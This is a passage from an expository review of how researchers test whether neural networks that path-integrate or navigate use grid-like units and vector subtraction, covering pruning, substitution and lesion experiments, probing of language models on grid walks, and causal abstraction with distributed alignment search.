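The two groups also disagreed about using single smooth bumps as the training target, which resemble real place cells more closely. Sorscher and colleagues released code in which this target led to lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the lattices to heavy dropout combined with particular learning rates and training methods. When they reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network path-integrated as well as before. Banino and colleagues likewise found that their grid-like units depended on regularisation.

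The two groups disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both accept that the readout target determines whether hexagonal units appear, but they disagree about how reliably the units appear when the target is right. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case against the broad claim that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues still links the two in its summary, which mentions "simple biologically plausible constraints" but not the shape of the target.

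In their 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington partly agree with both sides. They consider the unrealistic target a much more serious problem than the need for particular settings, which they don't think is fatal because the brain could have those settings. But they also argue that path integration aligns the units' lattices, which the target can't do. Networks that only have to encode position learn hexagonal units whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30° relative to each other. In animals, the cells of a module share one orientation, and training a network to path-integrate as well lines the lattices up. Some later models that combine path integration with limits on activity and a requirement that different places have clearly different codes learn several aligned modules without a centre-and-ring target. So path integration seems to shape grid-like units without being enough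 to produce them on its own.

None of this shows whether a network uses its grid-like units to path-integrate. For the network of Banino and colleagues, we can partly tell from the architecture. The grid-like units are in the linear layer, where units aren't connected to each other and each unit's activity depends only on its current input from the recurrent layer. These units therefore can't carry a position from one step to the next. The recurrent layer must add up the movements, and the linear units help turn the result into place-like outputs.

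### Pruning the grid-like units

In the simpler networks of Sorscher and colleagues, the grid-like units are themselves recurrent, so they could hold the position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*. They used the same architecture and the same target settings. If v is the velocity, g the activity of the 4,096 recurrent units and p the activity of 512 place-like outputs, the network computes

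g_t = ReLU(Wg_{t−1} + Vv_t) and p_t = softmax(Dg_t),

where W, V and D are tables of weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax scales the outputs to add up to 1. The network receives its starting position and then 20 velocities, and has to report its position after each one. Schøyen and colleagues trained it in three environments of the same shape but with the place-like outputs reassigned to random locations, much as real place cells change their preferred places when an animal enters a new room.

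They then sorted the recurrent units into 18 clusters and examined the shape traced by each cluster's joint activity. Three clusters, totalling 604 units, together formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A position code has this shape if it repeats in two directions. As an animal walks far enough in one direction, the activity goes once around the doughnut's hole and returns to the same pattern. In the other direction, it returns by looping through the hole. The activity of a grid module in a rat's brain also forms a torus. But most of the 604 units were band-like, with activity in parallel stripes.

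Schøyen and colleagues compared the 604 torus units with the 604 units that had the highest grid scores across the three environments. The two groups had 56 units in common. Two groups of that size chosen at random from the 4,096 units would share about 89 (604 × 604 / 4,096), and Schøyen and colleagues put the probability of so small an overlap at around one in 10,000. So the units that looked most like grid cells were less likely than average to belong to the torus.

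To prune a unit, they set all its incoming weights to zero, which keeps its activity at zero. They pruned randomly chosen units from each group, ten at a time, and measured the position error at the twentieth step. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Units removed | Effect on path integration | Effect on the torus |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Error rises slowly | Still intact after 200 |
| High grid score | About the same as random | Not reported |
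| Toroidal | Error rises much faster; ability almost gone once the torus breaks | Weakened after 50, broken after 200 |

The comparison with random pruning is essential because removing a few hundred units from any network will probably do some harm. Some of the harm in the first two rows may come from toroidal units that were among those removed, since 200 random units include about 29 toroidal units on average and 200 high-scoring units include about 19.

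The high-scoring units may still serve a function. When Schøyen and colleagues pruned them, the error was nearly the same at every step. If pruning had damaged the integration, the error should have grown with each step, because integration errors accumulate. An extra drift of 1 cm per step would reach 20 cm after 20 steps, whereas a 5 cm error from a faulty readout would stay at 5 cm. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid-like units help convert the position into place-like outputs. This agrees with the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which the hexagonal pattern is a response to the readout target.

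The study covers only one family of networks, with the target settings most favourable to grids, and the networks have only one module. Two small clusters of units that respond near walls affected the error considerably, but Schøyen and colleagues left the clusters' role for later work. The networks also didn't learn 10 or 50 environments well, so the torus isn't a general solution they can reuse in any number of rooms.

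### How band-like units could add up movements

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows through a similar network by pruning the connections between groups of units instead of the units themselves. In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, they report that velocity first reaches the band-like units, that band-like and grid-like units then integrate it together, and that the grid-like units output the location. They give the grid-like units a larger role than Schøyen and colleagues do, but the band-like units are central in both studies.

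Dorrell and Whittington explain the result as a division of a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Suppose a group of band-like units repeats every λ cm along a direction e. The group only has to track a phase φ, the position along e within one repeat, and update it at every step:

φ ← φ + 2π(e · v)Δt / λ.

For example, if the stripes repeat every 60 cm from west to east, a step of 15 cm in a direction 60° north of east moves the animal 7.5 cm east, so the phase advances by an eighth of a cycle. A second group of units tracks phase in the same way along another direction. Each phase is a position on a ring, so the two phases together give a position on a torus.

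Grid-like units can be a by-product of this. Adding stripes in three directions 60° apart gives a hexagonal lattice, so a unit that sums the activity of suitable band-like units will have a high grid score. If the unit only feeds the output, removing it does not affect the stored phases.

This differs from the attractor circuit that neuroscientists designed for grid cells, where the grid cells hold the position and update it by shifting their pattern of activity. In terms of Marr's levels, the two systems are more alike than they look, because both compute the same function and represent position as a point on a torus that moves with the animal's velocity. They differ in how they divide the update into parts and in which units hold the result. It is therefore accurate to say that the network Schøyen and colleagues studied path-integrates with a periodic position code, but mostly false to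 say that its grid-like units do the path integration.

### Single units and populations

The grid score missed the important band-like units because it measures each unit from its own rate map, and the torus is a property of hundreds of units together. The high-scoring units did not form any simple shape as a group, and what structure they had changed from one environment to the next, while the torus persisted in all three.

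Schaeffer and colleagues give a general reason to expect such mismatches. A task that requires a network to track a few quantities constrains those quantities more tightly than the tuning of each unit, because there are many ways to spread them over thousands of units. For example, a network that tracks a position (x, y) might have one unit for x and another for y, or one for x + y and another for x − y. Both versions store the same position and can update it equally well, but the first has rate maps with stripes parallel to the walls, while the second has diagonal stripes. Which version a network learns can depend on its random starting weights, its activation function or the penalty on activity.

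A unit is called "grid-like" because of its rate map. The rate map doesn't show which units the unit receives input from or which ones it affects, and its contribution to the network depends on both. The same applies to "place-like" and "border-like" units.

### Path integration without grid-like units

The 11,000 networks already include thousands that path-integrate without a single grid-like unit, so networks in general don't need them. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) examined one such network more closely in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*. They avoided giving the network a prescribed place-cell target. Instead, a fixed rule decoded position from the output units, whatever patterns those units developed. If pᵢ is the activity of output unit i and μᵢ is its centre, the average location at which it has been active, the decoded position is

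x̂ = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ.

Suppose one unit is centred at 20 cm along a track and another at 60 cm, and the second is three times as active. The decoded position is then 50 cm. Training reduced the squared error of this estimate and penalised high activity in the recurrent layer.

The network learned to track its position in six environments. Its output units came to resemble place cells, and its most active recurrent units responded along walls. None resembled grid cells. When Pettersen and colleagues disturbed the recurrent activity with noise, it returned to its earlier pattern, which suggests that the network has something like an attractor without grid-like units. Across the population, the centres of the place-like units tended to lie on a rough hexagonal lattice, though no single unit had a hexagonal rate map.

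Unlike the network in the pruning study, this one didn't receive its starting position. It had to work out where it was by moving around, and its error fell as it explored. Its only information about the walls was that its paths never crossed them. Units that respond near walls are well suited to this problem, but they might be less useful in an arena without boundaries. Pettersen and colleagues say the result shows that other kinds of unit can support path integration, but doesn't rule out grid cells as the basis for it in animals.

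### Evidence from animals

Dorrell and Whittington review several kinds of evidence that grid cells matter for path integration in animals. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains most known grid cells, impairs path integration. Mice with a genetic form of Alzheimer's disease have disrupted grid cells and also path-integrate poorly. In the most precise experiment, Mariana Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate from the medial entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas in mice. Grid cells lost their regular firing pattern while other cells with spatial responses kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration.

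Dorrell and Whittington call this evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues, citing the same experiment, wrote in 2023 that there was little direct evidence, because experimenters can't cleanly separate grid cells from the rest of the area. Both descriptions are fair, because the experiment by Gil and colleagues is much more selective than cutting out tissue, but it affects every cell that would have had the missing receptors. Some of those cells may contribute to path integration without firing in an obvious spatial pattern. In a network, researchers can silence exactly the units they choose and leave every other weight unchanged.

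The results from animals and networks are consistent. In rats, the cells that form the torus are grid cells, so disrupting them should disrupt path integration. In the network of Schøyen and colleagues, the units that form the torus are mostly band-like, and pruning them destroyed path integration. A researcher who pruned the grid-like units because they resemble grid cells would have missed the units that path integration mainly depended on.

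Pruning can't establish what the toroidal units represent. Path integration would also collapse if these units only relayed the velocity to other units that held the position, or if they only kept the rest of the network's activity stable. One could distinguish these cases by moving the activity a quarter of the way around the torus mid-journey. If the torus holds the position, the reported position should jump by a quarter of a repeat in the corresponding direction, and later movements should add to the new value.

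## Changing the goal and position codes inside a navigating agent

Moving the activity part of the way around a torus is an example of substitution, in which an experimenter replaces a variable inside a running network with a value it could have had in other circumstances. Nearly every account predicts that an agent will do worse after a lesion, which only removes the variable, but a substitution can cause a specific mistake that few accounts predict. Suppose an agent at (3, 1) has a goal at (7, 4), and an experimenter replaces its goal code with the code for (3, 5). According to the vector account, the agent should go 4 units north and search there.

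Banino and colleagues used both methods on the navigating agent they built at DeepMind. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Kumaran and colleagues wrote that the agent "calculates a vector" to its goal. In the more cautious research paper, Banino and colleagues say they expect one of the agent's networks to perform this calculation, and they give four lines of evidence for vector navigation.

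### The agent's architecture

The agent contains three networks. One is a vision module that estimates the agent's position and heading from camera images. Another is the grid network, a version of the paper's path-integrating network with 256 linear units instead of 512. About a fifth of the 256 units are grid-like. The grid network receives noisy velocity signals and, on about 5% of steps, the vision module's estimate, which helps it correct its drift. The activity of its linear units is the agent's current position code.

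The policy network, a recurrent network of 256 units, chooses the movements. It receives a processed camera image, the last reward, the last action, the current position code and the goal code, and it outputs a probability for each of six actions and an estimate of future reward. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, the program copies the activity of the linear units and feeds the copy to the policy network as the goal code on every later step. The goal code is all zeros until the agent has found the goal.

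This design builds in much of the vector algorithm. Banino and colleagues trained the grid network directly to track position and programmed the step that stores the goal. The policy network had to learn from rewards how to turn the two codes into movements. The subtraction is therefore the main part of the account that would have had to emerge without being directly trained or programmed.

The simplest test used a square arena 2.5 m wide with an unmarked goal. The goal moved at the start of each episode, which lasted 5,400 steps, or about 90 seconds. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a random place. It usually explored until it found the goal and then returned by direct paths. Banino and colleagues report that it scored 289 on average, or about 29 arrivals per episode. A "place-cell agent", whose policy network received the true activity of simulated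 place cells instead of the grid network's codes, scored 238.

### Substituting the goal code

After the agent had reached the goal six times, Banino and colleagues replaced its goal code with the position code from a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, although the goal wasn't there. They plotted a path showing this but gave no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the substitution works.

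The result still shows that the agent's destination depends on the goal code. The substitution didn't change the camera view, so a purely response-based agent would have carried on to the real goal. So would an agent that ignored the goal code and relied on its own memory of where the goal was.

However, a learned table over pairs of position and goal codes could pass the same test. The arena is 10 by 10 squares, which gives 10,000 pairs of position and goal at that resolution. Training lasted a billion steps, or about 185,000 episodes. If the goals were evenly spread, each square held the goal in about 1,850 episodes. The substituted code came from the same arena, so the policy network had very probably received similar codes as real goals many times. One could test the table account by keeping goals out of one region throughout training and then substituting codes from that region.

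Navigating networks memorise when their training allows it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that received only their own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths. It always reached the goal there but never in a new building. Agents trained in many buildings, with coordinates that were reset every episode, reached the goal in 95% of episodes in new buildings. In Banino and colleagues' arena, the textures, cue and goal changed between episodes, but the arena's size and the layout of the simulated place cells stayed the same, so a learned table is a realistic possibility.

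### Withholding the goal code

Banino and colleagues also trained an agent that never received a goal code. It averaged 123 points, slightly more than the 112 averaged by A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning agent with neither a goal code nor a position code.

The paper calls this "lesioning" the goal code, but the agent never had one. The experiment shows that the code is valuable during training. It doesn't show what a network trained with the code does with it. A lookup table over position and goal codes would also be useless without the goal code, so the result doesn't favour subtraction over a lookup table.

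The low score of the agent without a goal code shows how much the designers contributed by programming the storage step. That agent still received its current position code at every time step, so its policy network could in principle have learned to store the code on reaching the goal. The score suggests it didn't learn to do this well.

### Decoding distance and direction

If the policy network subtracts position from goal, its activity should contain the distance and direction to the goal. Banino and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict both, using data from 200 episodes. They tested the decoders eight steps after the agent had first found the goal and restarted elsewhere. By then the agent had moved enough to work out where it was but hadn't yet had a chance to practise the route.

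They measured accuracy as the correlation r between decoded and true values. It was higher than in the place-cell agent by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. In a maze with several rooms, the differences were 0.44 and 0.52. In the square arena, episodes with smaller decoding errors tended to have more accurate movements afterwards, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

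The policy network might contain distance and direction for other reasons. It has to estimate future reward, which is higher near the goal, so it needs something like distance even if its movements come from a table. Direction is close to what a navigation table outputs. A decoder can therefore find both quantities in an agent that never subtracts its position from the goal's.

Banino and colleagues also don't report decoding from the position and goal codes that enter the policy network, a control that would separate what the policy network computes from what the decoder computes. The place-cell agent scored 238 with weaker distance and direction codes, so strong codes may help but don't seem necessary for fairly good navigation.

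### Silencing grid-like units

For the lesion experiment, Banino and colleagues trained a separate agent while silencing a random 20% of the units in its goal code, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. This prepared the policy network for an incomplete code. They then silenced 64 of the 256 units and ran 100 episodes for each choice of units. Their supplement gives the scores.

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
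|---|---|
| The 64 with the highest grid scores | 126.1 |
| 64 at random, sparing units strongly tuned to heading | 152.5 |
| 64 with several patches of activity but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units also reduced the decoding of distance, to r = 0.38, compared with 0.45 after the random lesion. The last row of the table is an especially useful control because those units also respond to places in several patches. It helps rule out the possibility that silencing any such units would do as much harm.

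The results show that the grid-like units contribute more to the goal code than the units in either comparison group, but not that the policy network subtracts grid codes. The grid-like units may simply carry more information about location, in which case losing them would also harm an agent that looked up its moves. A fairer comparison would match the groups by how accurately each one identifies a place.

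These results need not conflict with the pruning study by Schøyen and colleagues, in which removing units with high grid scores did about as much harm as removing random ones. A unit can help identify a place without helping to add up movements. Schøyen and colleagues pruned units from the network that tracked position, whereas Banino and colleagues silenced units only in a stored copy of the code for one place.

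Banino and colleagues chose which units to silence by their grid score, regardless of their spacing. Silencing only the units with one spacing would test the vector account more directly, because it would show whether the agent makes the specific errors expected from subtracting an incomplete periodic code.

The effect of a lesion also depends on training. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, gave agents both camera images and a vector to the goal. Agents that sometimes lost one input during training could later navigate almost perfectly with either input alone, while agents that always had both were only partly successful when one was missing. Both groups learned the task with both inputs present, so someone who tested only the second group might have concluded that the task requires images and a goal vector together.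 Banino and colleagues similarly suggest that their lesions had relatively mild effects because the agent had trained with incomplete goal codes.

### Shortcuts and larger mazes

Banino and colleagues also tested their agents in mazes where the goal was a visible object. In one of these mazes, doors opened and closed at random each time the agent reached the goal.

| Maze | Agent with grid network | Place-cell agent | A3C |
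|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
| Larger version with doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 |
| Five corridors with a new shortcut | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

In the five-corridor maze, only an outer corridor was open until the agent first reached the goal. Then all five opened, and the grid-network agent usually took the most direct one. In another maze, the shortest corridors were closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent could not enter them or see inside. When they opened, the grid-network agent used them, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer routes.

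Neither a fixed route nor a graph of known passages can explain how the agent uses a corridor it has never entered, unless the graph also stores lengths and angles. But a table of the goal's rough direction might be enough, because the agent could go through the open door that best matches that direction. The policy network has no trained entries for places inside the corridor, but it hardly needs any, since the walls leave only one way forward.

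The larger maze is harder to handle with a lookup table because many pairs of position and goal were new. Its floor measured 2.7 × 4.25 m, compared with 2.7 × 2.7 m during training, and the network's weights stayed fixed. Banino and colleagues' agent did much better than the others, which is probably the best behavioural evidence against simple memorisation.

A3C, which had no position or goal code, scored 219.4 in the larger maze, about 60% of the score of the agent with the grid network. An agent can evidently do quite well there using only its camera and its memory of recent views. The grid network had learned its position code in a smaller area. To interpret the result, we would need to know how accurately the grid network tracked position outside that area, and whether the policy network went straight towards goals that were out of view.

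### The untested subtraction

Nobody replaced the current position code in these experiments, although the vector account predicts what errors an agent with a false position should make. Nobody tried the common-shift test either, which changes the goal and position codes together.

The tests so far also examine only the policy network's inputs and outputs. To find the subtraction, researchers would have to identify activity inside the network that represents displacement, change it, and check that the agent turns and stops as predicted.

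The hand-designed model in *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* uses one population of grid cells to encode the current place and another to encode the destination. A decoding mechanism built to subtract one from the other receives both and calculates the vector between them. In the DeepMind agent, the corresponding part is a trained recurrent network that also handles images, rewards and past actions, so the agent's design doesn't show whether it subtracts.

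No published study appears to have traced how the original policy network combines its goal and position codes. Banino and colleagues said they couldn't release the code for their reinforcement-learning agents because it contained proprietary components, so outsiders would have to rebuild the agent first.

The closest later study is probably Lan, Hunt and Summerfield's *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025). They trained 20 recurrent agents to navigate an 8 × 8 grid with an object in every square. An agent could move by choosing either a direction or a neighbouring object. When both options were available, the agents chose directions 73% of the time, but favoured objects next to landmarks and goals. People did much the same.

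In each agent, Lan and colleagues found ten "vector" units, whose activity best predicted the agent's preferences among directions, and ten "transition" units, which best predicted its preferences among objects. Silencing the vector units did more harm when the agent could choose only directions, and silencing the transition units did more harm when it could choose only objects. The vector units also gave more accurate estimates of the agent's position and goal than the transition units did, although there was no strong evidence of grid cells.

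This is good evidence that the two kinds of choice depend on partly separate units. But Lan and colleagues selected the vector units because these units predicted the direction outputs, so silencing them would probably disrupt those outputs whether the network had subtracted two positions or looked up the answer. The name "vector unit" therefore describes the choices a unit supports, and the study doesn't establish how the network computes them.

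Vijayabaskaran and Cheng say that vector-based movement requires a step "analogous to vector subtraction". In their main model, they skip this step by giving the agent the already computed distance and direction. That is reasonable for studying how an agent combines a vector with vision, but we can't learn from their agent whether networks learn to subtract.

### Goal codes that a network learned by itself

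Researchers knew where to find the goal code in the DeepMind agent because they had wired it in. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had to find a goal code that the network had learned. The network receives an image of a whole maze from above and moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the trained network sometimes moves the mouse there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

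Mini and colleagues looked at a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 channels, activity marked the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activity with activity from a different maze and checked the network's preferred action at a junction between the routes to the cheese and the corner. The preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

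The 11% is an important control because activity from another maze differs in many ways, such as the positions of the walls, and any of these differences might affect the network. If Mini and colleagues had tested only mazes with different cheese locations, they would have credited the whole 40% to the goal. The remaining 60% is hard to interpret without more detail, since moving the cheese may not change the correct turn at that junction.

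The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at the desired location. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must also carry information about the cheese outside those channels.

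Substitution tests can fail when a network stores the goal in more than one place. If the network keeps two copies and continues to use the second when the first changes, replacing only the first will have no effect. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the goal. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter should try changing all the copies together, as well as the input.

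A transplant can also succeed without showing how the original agent uses its memory. Wijmans and colleagues let an agent explore a route, then copied its final memory into a second agent, which had to travel the same route. The second agent scored 85% for path efficiency, compared with 63% for the first. Its score was 13 points higher than with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. But because Wijmans and colleagues had trained the second agent to use such memories, it may have learned, like a decoder, to extract information that the first agent never used. Putting the memory back into the first agent's network, without further training, would better test how that network uses it.

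### A map or a list of directions

Interventions can also help distinguish a network that has built an internal map from one that keeps relying on a record of its movements. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, on walks through a 4 × 4 grid. Each walk was a sequence of place names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names changed with each walk, so a model had to infer the layout from the walk itself.

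Their "foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second model received a walk that visited all 16 places once and had to write the shortest path between two of them. They made a third by training the second model further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, each followed by a shortest-path problem.

A language model of this kind keeps a separate set of activations for each token, here a place name or direction, and updates it at every layer. Later tokens can copy information from earlier ones. Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the most recent direction and all the place names unchanged. If the model stayed accurate, it had already copied the information it needed from those tokens to others.

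The foraging model had to complete loops. For example, after moving one step each north, west, south and east, it should name the place where it started. Zeroing the directions in the early layers made it fail almost every time on loops of 4 to 12 steps. When the directions were zeroed at layer 8 or later, it was right 100% of the time. Two-step loops needed less processing, with accuracy at 65% by layer 1 and 100% by layer 2. In these loops the model only has to reverse its last move, and parts of layer 1 consistently attended to the previous place.

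The shortest-path models showed no such jump, and their accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers zeroed the directions at later and later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep relying on the directions throughout, while the foraging model turns them into a self-sufficient map by layer 8. Linear decoding supports the conclusion about the foraging model, where a linear decoder for a place's coordinates explained 15% of the variation at layer 1 and 93% at layer 8.

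The foraging model completed loops while the others planned paths, so some of the difference between the accuracy curves could come from the tasks rather than the models. Another possible explanation for the jump at layer 8 is that the model has already worked out the answer by then and stored it with the final token, so it would no longer need the directions or a map. The decoder shows that coordinates are available at that layer, but not that the answer depends on them.

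Baumgartner and colleagues' test of directions is more convincing because it used substitution. They copied the layer-1 activity for a direction in one walk over the activity for a different direction in a second walk. In 97.4% of trials, the model output the place that lay in the substituted direction from its position in the second walk. In 2.2%, it output the answer from the first walk. The model therefore combines the substituted direction with its current position, as an account in terms of position and movement predicts. A similar test of the map would replace one place's coordinates at layer 8 with another's and check whether the model's next answer changes to match.

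## Testing a whole algorithm against a network by matched interventions

Each substitution in the navigating agents changed one quantity, such as the goal, and tested one predicted effect. An algorithm implies many such predictions, because its variables can take many combinations of values. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory for testing these predictions together. Researchers make matching changes to the network and the algorithm, and the algorithm describes the network if the effects always match.

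### The matching condition

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, with variables such as position and goal.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the model then uses that value to compute everything downstream. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a source input, records the variable's value, and then runs the model on a base input with the variable held at that value.

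To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of units, and translates the activity of those units into a value of the variable. It can leave some units unassigned. Let τ translate a complete state of the network N into a state of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions. The condition is

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

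for every intervention i that the map can translate. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their account of implementation on this condition. If i only sets the inputs, the condition requires correct outputs and variables that someone can decode. If i also changes internal variables, the network has to use them, and respond to each combination of their values as the algorithm would. (The map must come from a limited class, because with unrestricted maps nearly any algorithm fits.)

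### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a network for the task of judging whether two pairs are alike. The algorithm is the two-stage one:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂].

The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1 here. Its first hidden layer computes

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

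Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, at most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero. Their sum, p, is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't. The sum of H₃ and H₄, q, does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output combines these with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

Y is 0 if both pairs match. It is also 0 if neither does, because the sum in brackets is then −1.98. If only one pair matches, Y is 0.01. The last two weights have to be negative because, if they were +0.99, an input in which neither pair matches would give 1.98 and the network would misclassify it.

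The alignment map assigns H₁ and H₂ to B₁, which is 1 when H₁ = H₂. It assigns H₃ and H₄ to B₂, which is 1 when H₃ = H₄, and Y to C, which is 1 when Y is 0. It leaves the second hidden layer unassigned.

Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source input is (0, 1, 0, 0). In the base, only the first pair matches, so the answer is 0. In the source, the first pair doesn't match, so B₁ = 0. If we copy this value into the base, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, and the algorithm's answer changes to 1.

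| Run | H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | Y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| H₁ and H₂ copied from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only H₁ copied from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The third row tests a wrong alignment, in which H₁ alone stands for B₁. H₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the network's answer differs from the algorithm's. This failure counts against the alignment but not against the algorithm, which fits perfectly under the first alignment.

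The fit depends on the range of inputs. If the inputs could be any numbers, (200, 0, 1, 0) would give p = 200 and q = 1, and Y would be 0.01. The network would classify the pairs as different in kind, although neither pair matches.

### Scoring an alignment

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for B₁. The correct alignment scores 100%, but the wrong one, with H₁ alone, still scores 69% (176 of 256). Copying a unit that has no effect would score 50%, because half of the sources have the same value of B₁ as the base.

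Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that the score reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. They also work through a larger version of the network with three possible shapes for each object. It has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for changing one variable and 531,441 for changing both at once. In most trained networks, researchers can test only a sample of the combinations.

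The score is also less demanding than the full condition. It uses only the algorithm's final output, not the values of its other variables (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026). Interchange interventions also use only values that some input produces, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats as a weaker form of abstraction. A high score therefore supports the account on the tested pairs, but according to *PLOT* (2026) it doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

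### Searching for directions instead of units

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°, h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°.

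The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, and its output is always correct. Suppose we take h₁ to stand for the first input and copy it from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm's output becomes "true" because both inputs now count as 1. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

If we first rotate the activity back by 20°, the new coordinates are the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate from the source and undoing the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, but its variables corresponded to directions in the activity rather than to units.

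Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find such directions automatically. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions that will stand for the variable.
2. Start with a random rotation R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
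5. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the matching interchange, and adjust R to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat with many pairs, and then score the result, ideally on new pairs.

If D selects the chosen coordinates and I is the identity, the altered activity is

h′ = R⁻¹[D R h_source + (I − D) R h_base].

The network's weights never change, so the search can only find a description of the activity. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many directions to use for a variable.

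Geiger, Wu and colleagues used this search to find the rotation that reveals the two-stage algorithm in a network trained to judge pairs. The algorithm scored up to 100% in the first layer. The alignments they tried with whole units scored at most 73%, so a researcher who looked only at units might well have rejected the algorithm. An alternative algorithm that stores the first object until the last step scored about 50%, which is chance. These scores are for the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

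However, directions can score perfectly even when they store only the inputs to a relation and the network has not yet computed the relation itself. The group also studied BERT, a language model, on a task that depends on whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Directions representing this relation scored 100%. But when the researchers searched within those directions, they could isolate the identity of one of the words with a score of up to 98%. The model was storing the two words separately and had not yet worked out the relation. In the network for pairs, the same search scored about 51%, so that network had computed whether the objects in the first pair match and no longer stored their identities in those directions. The vector account needs this kind of check, because a network could store position and goal separately without subtracting them.

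### Two algorithms that differ by a subtraction

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compared two algorithms for a counting task. Recurrent networks saw 1 to 20 items, then a signal, and had to produce one response per item. One algorithm keeps a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and stops at zero. The other keeps separate counts of items and responses, and stops when they are equal. The single count is the difference between these two counts.

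When items and responses were different symbols, the single count fitted better under rotations. Single units did badly. In a 20-unit network, two units seemed to track the count closely, but copying both scored only 40%. One learned direction in a network of that size scored 83%.

The choice of map affected the result. Grant and colleagues also tried linear maps that can rotate, stretch and skew the activity. With these maps, both algorithms scored above 95% in one type of recurrent network. This makes sense, because skewed axes can turn two counts into their difference. The looser maps are useful for controlling a network, but they make it harder to tell whether the network stores the two counts or their difference. For the vector account, this is a good reason to begin with rotations.

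### What a score below 100 percent can mean

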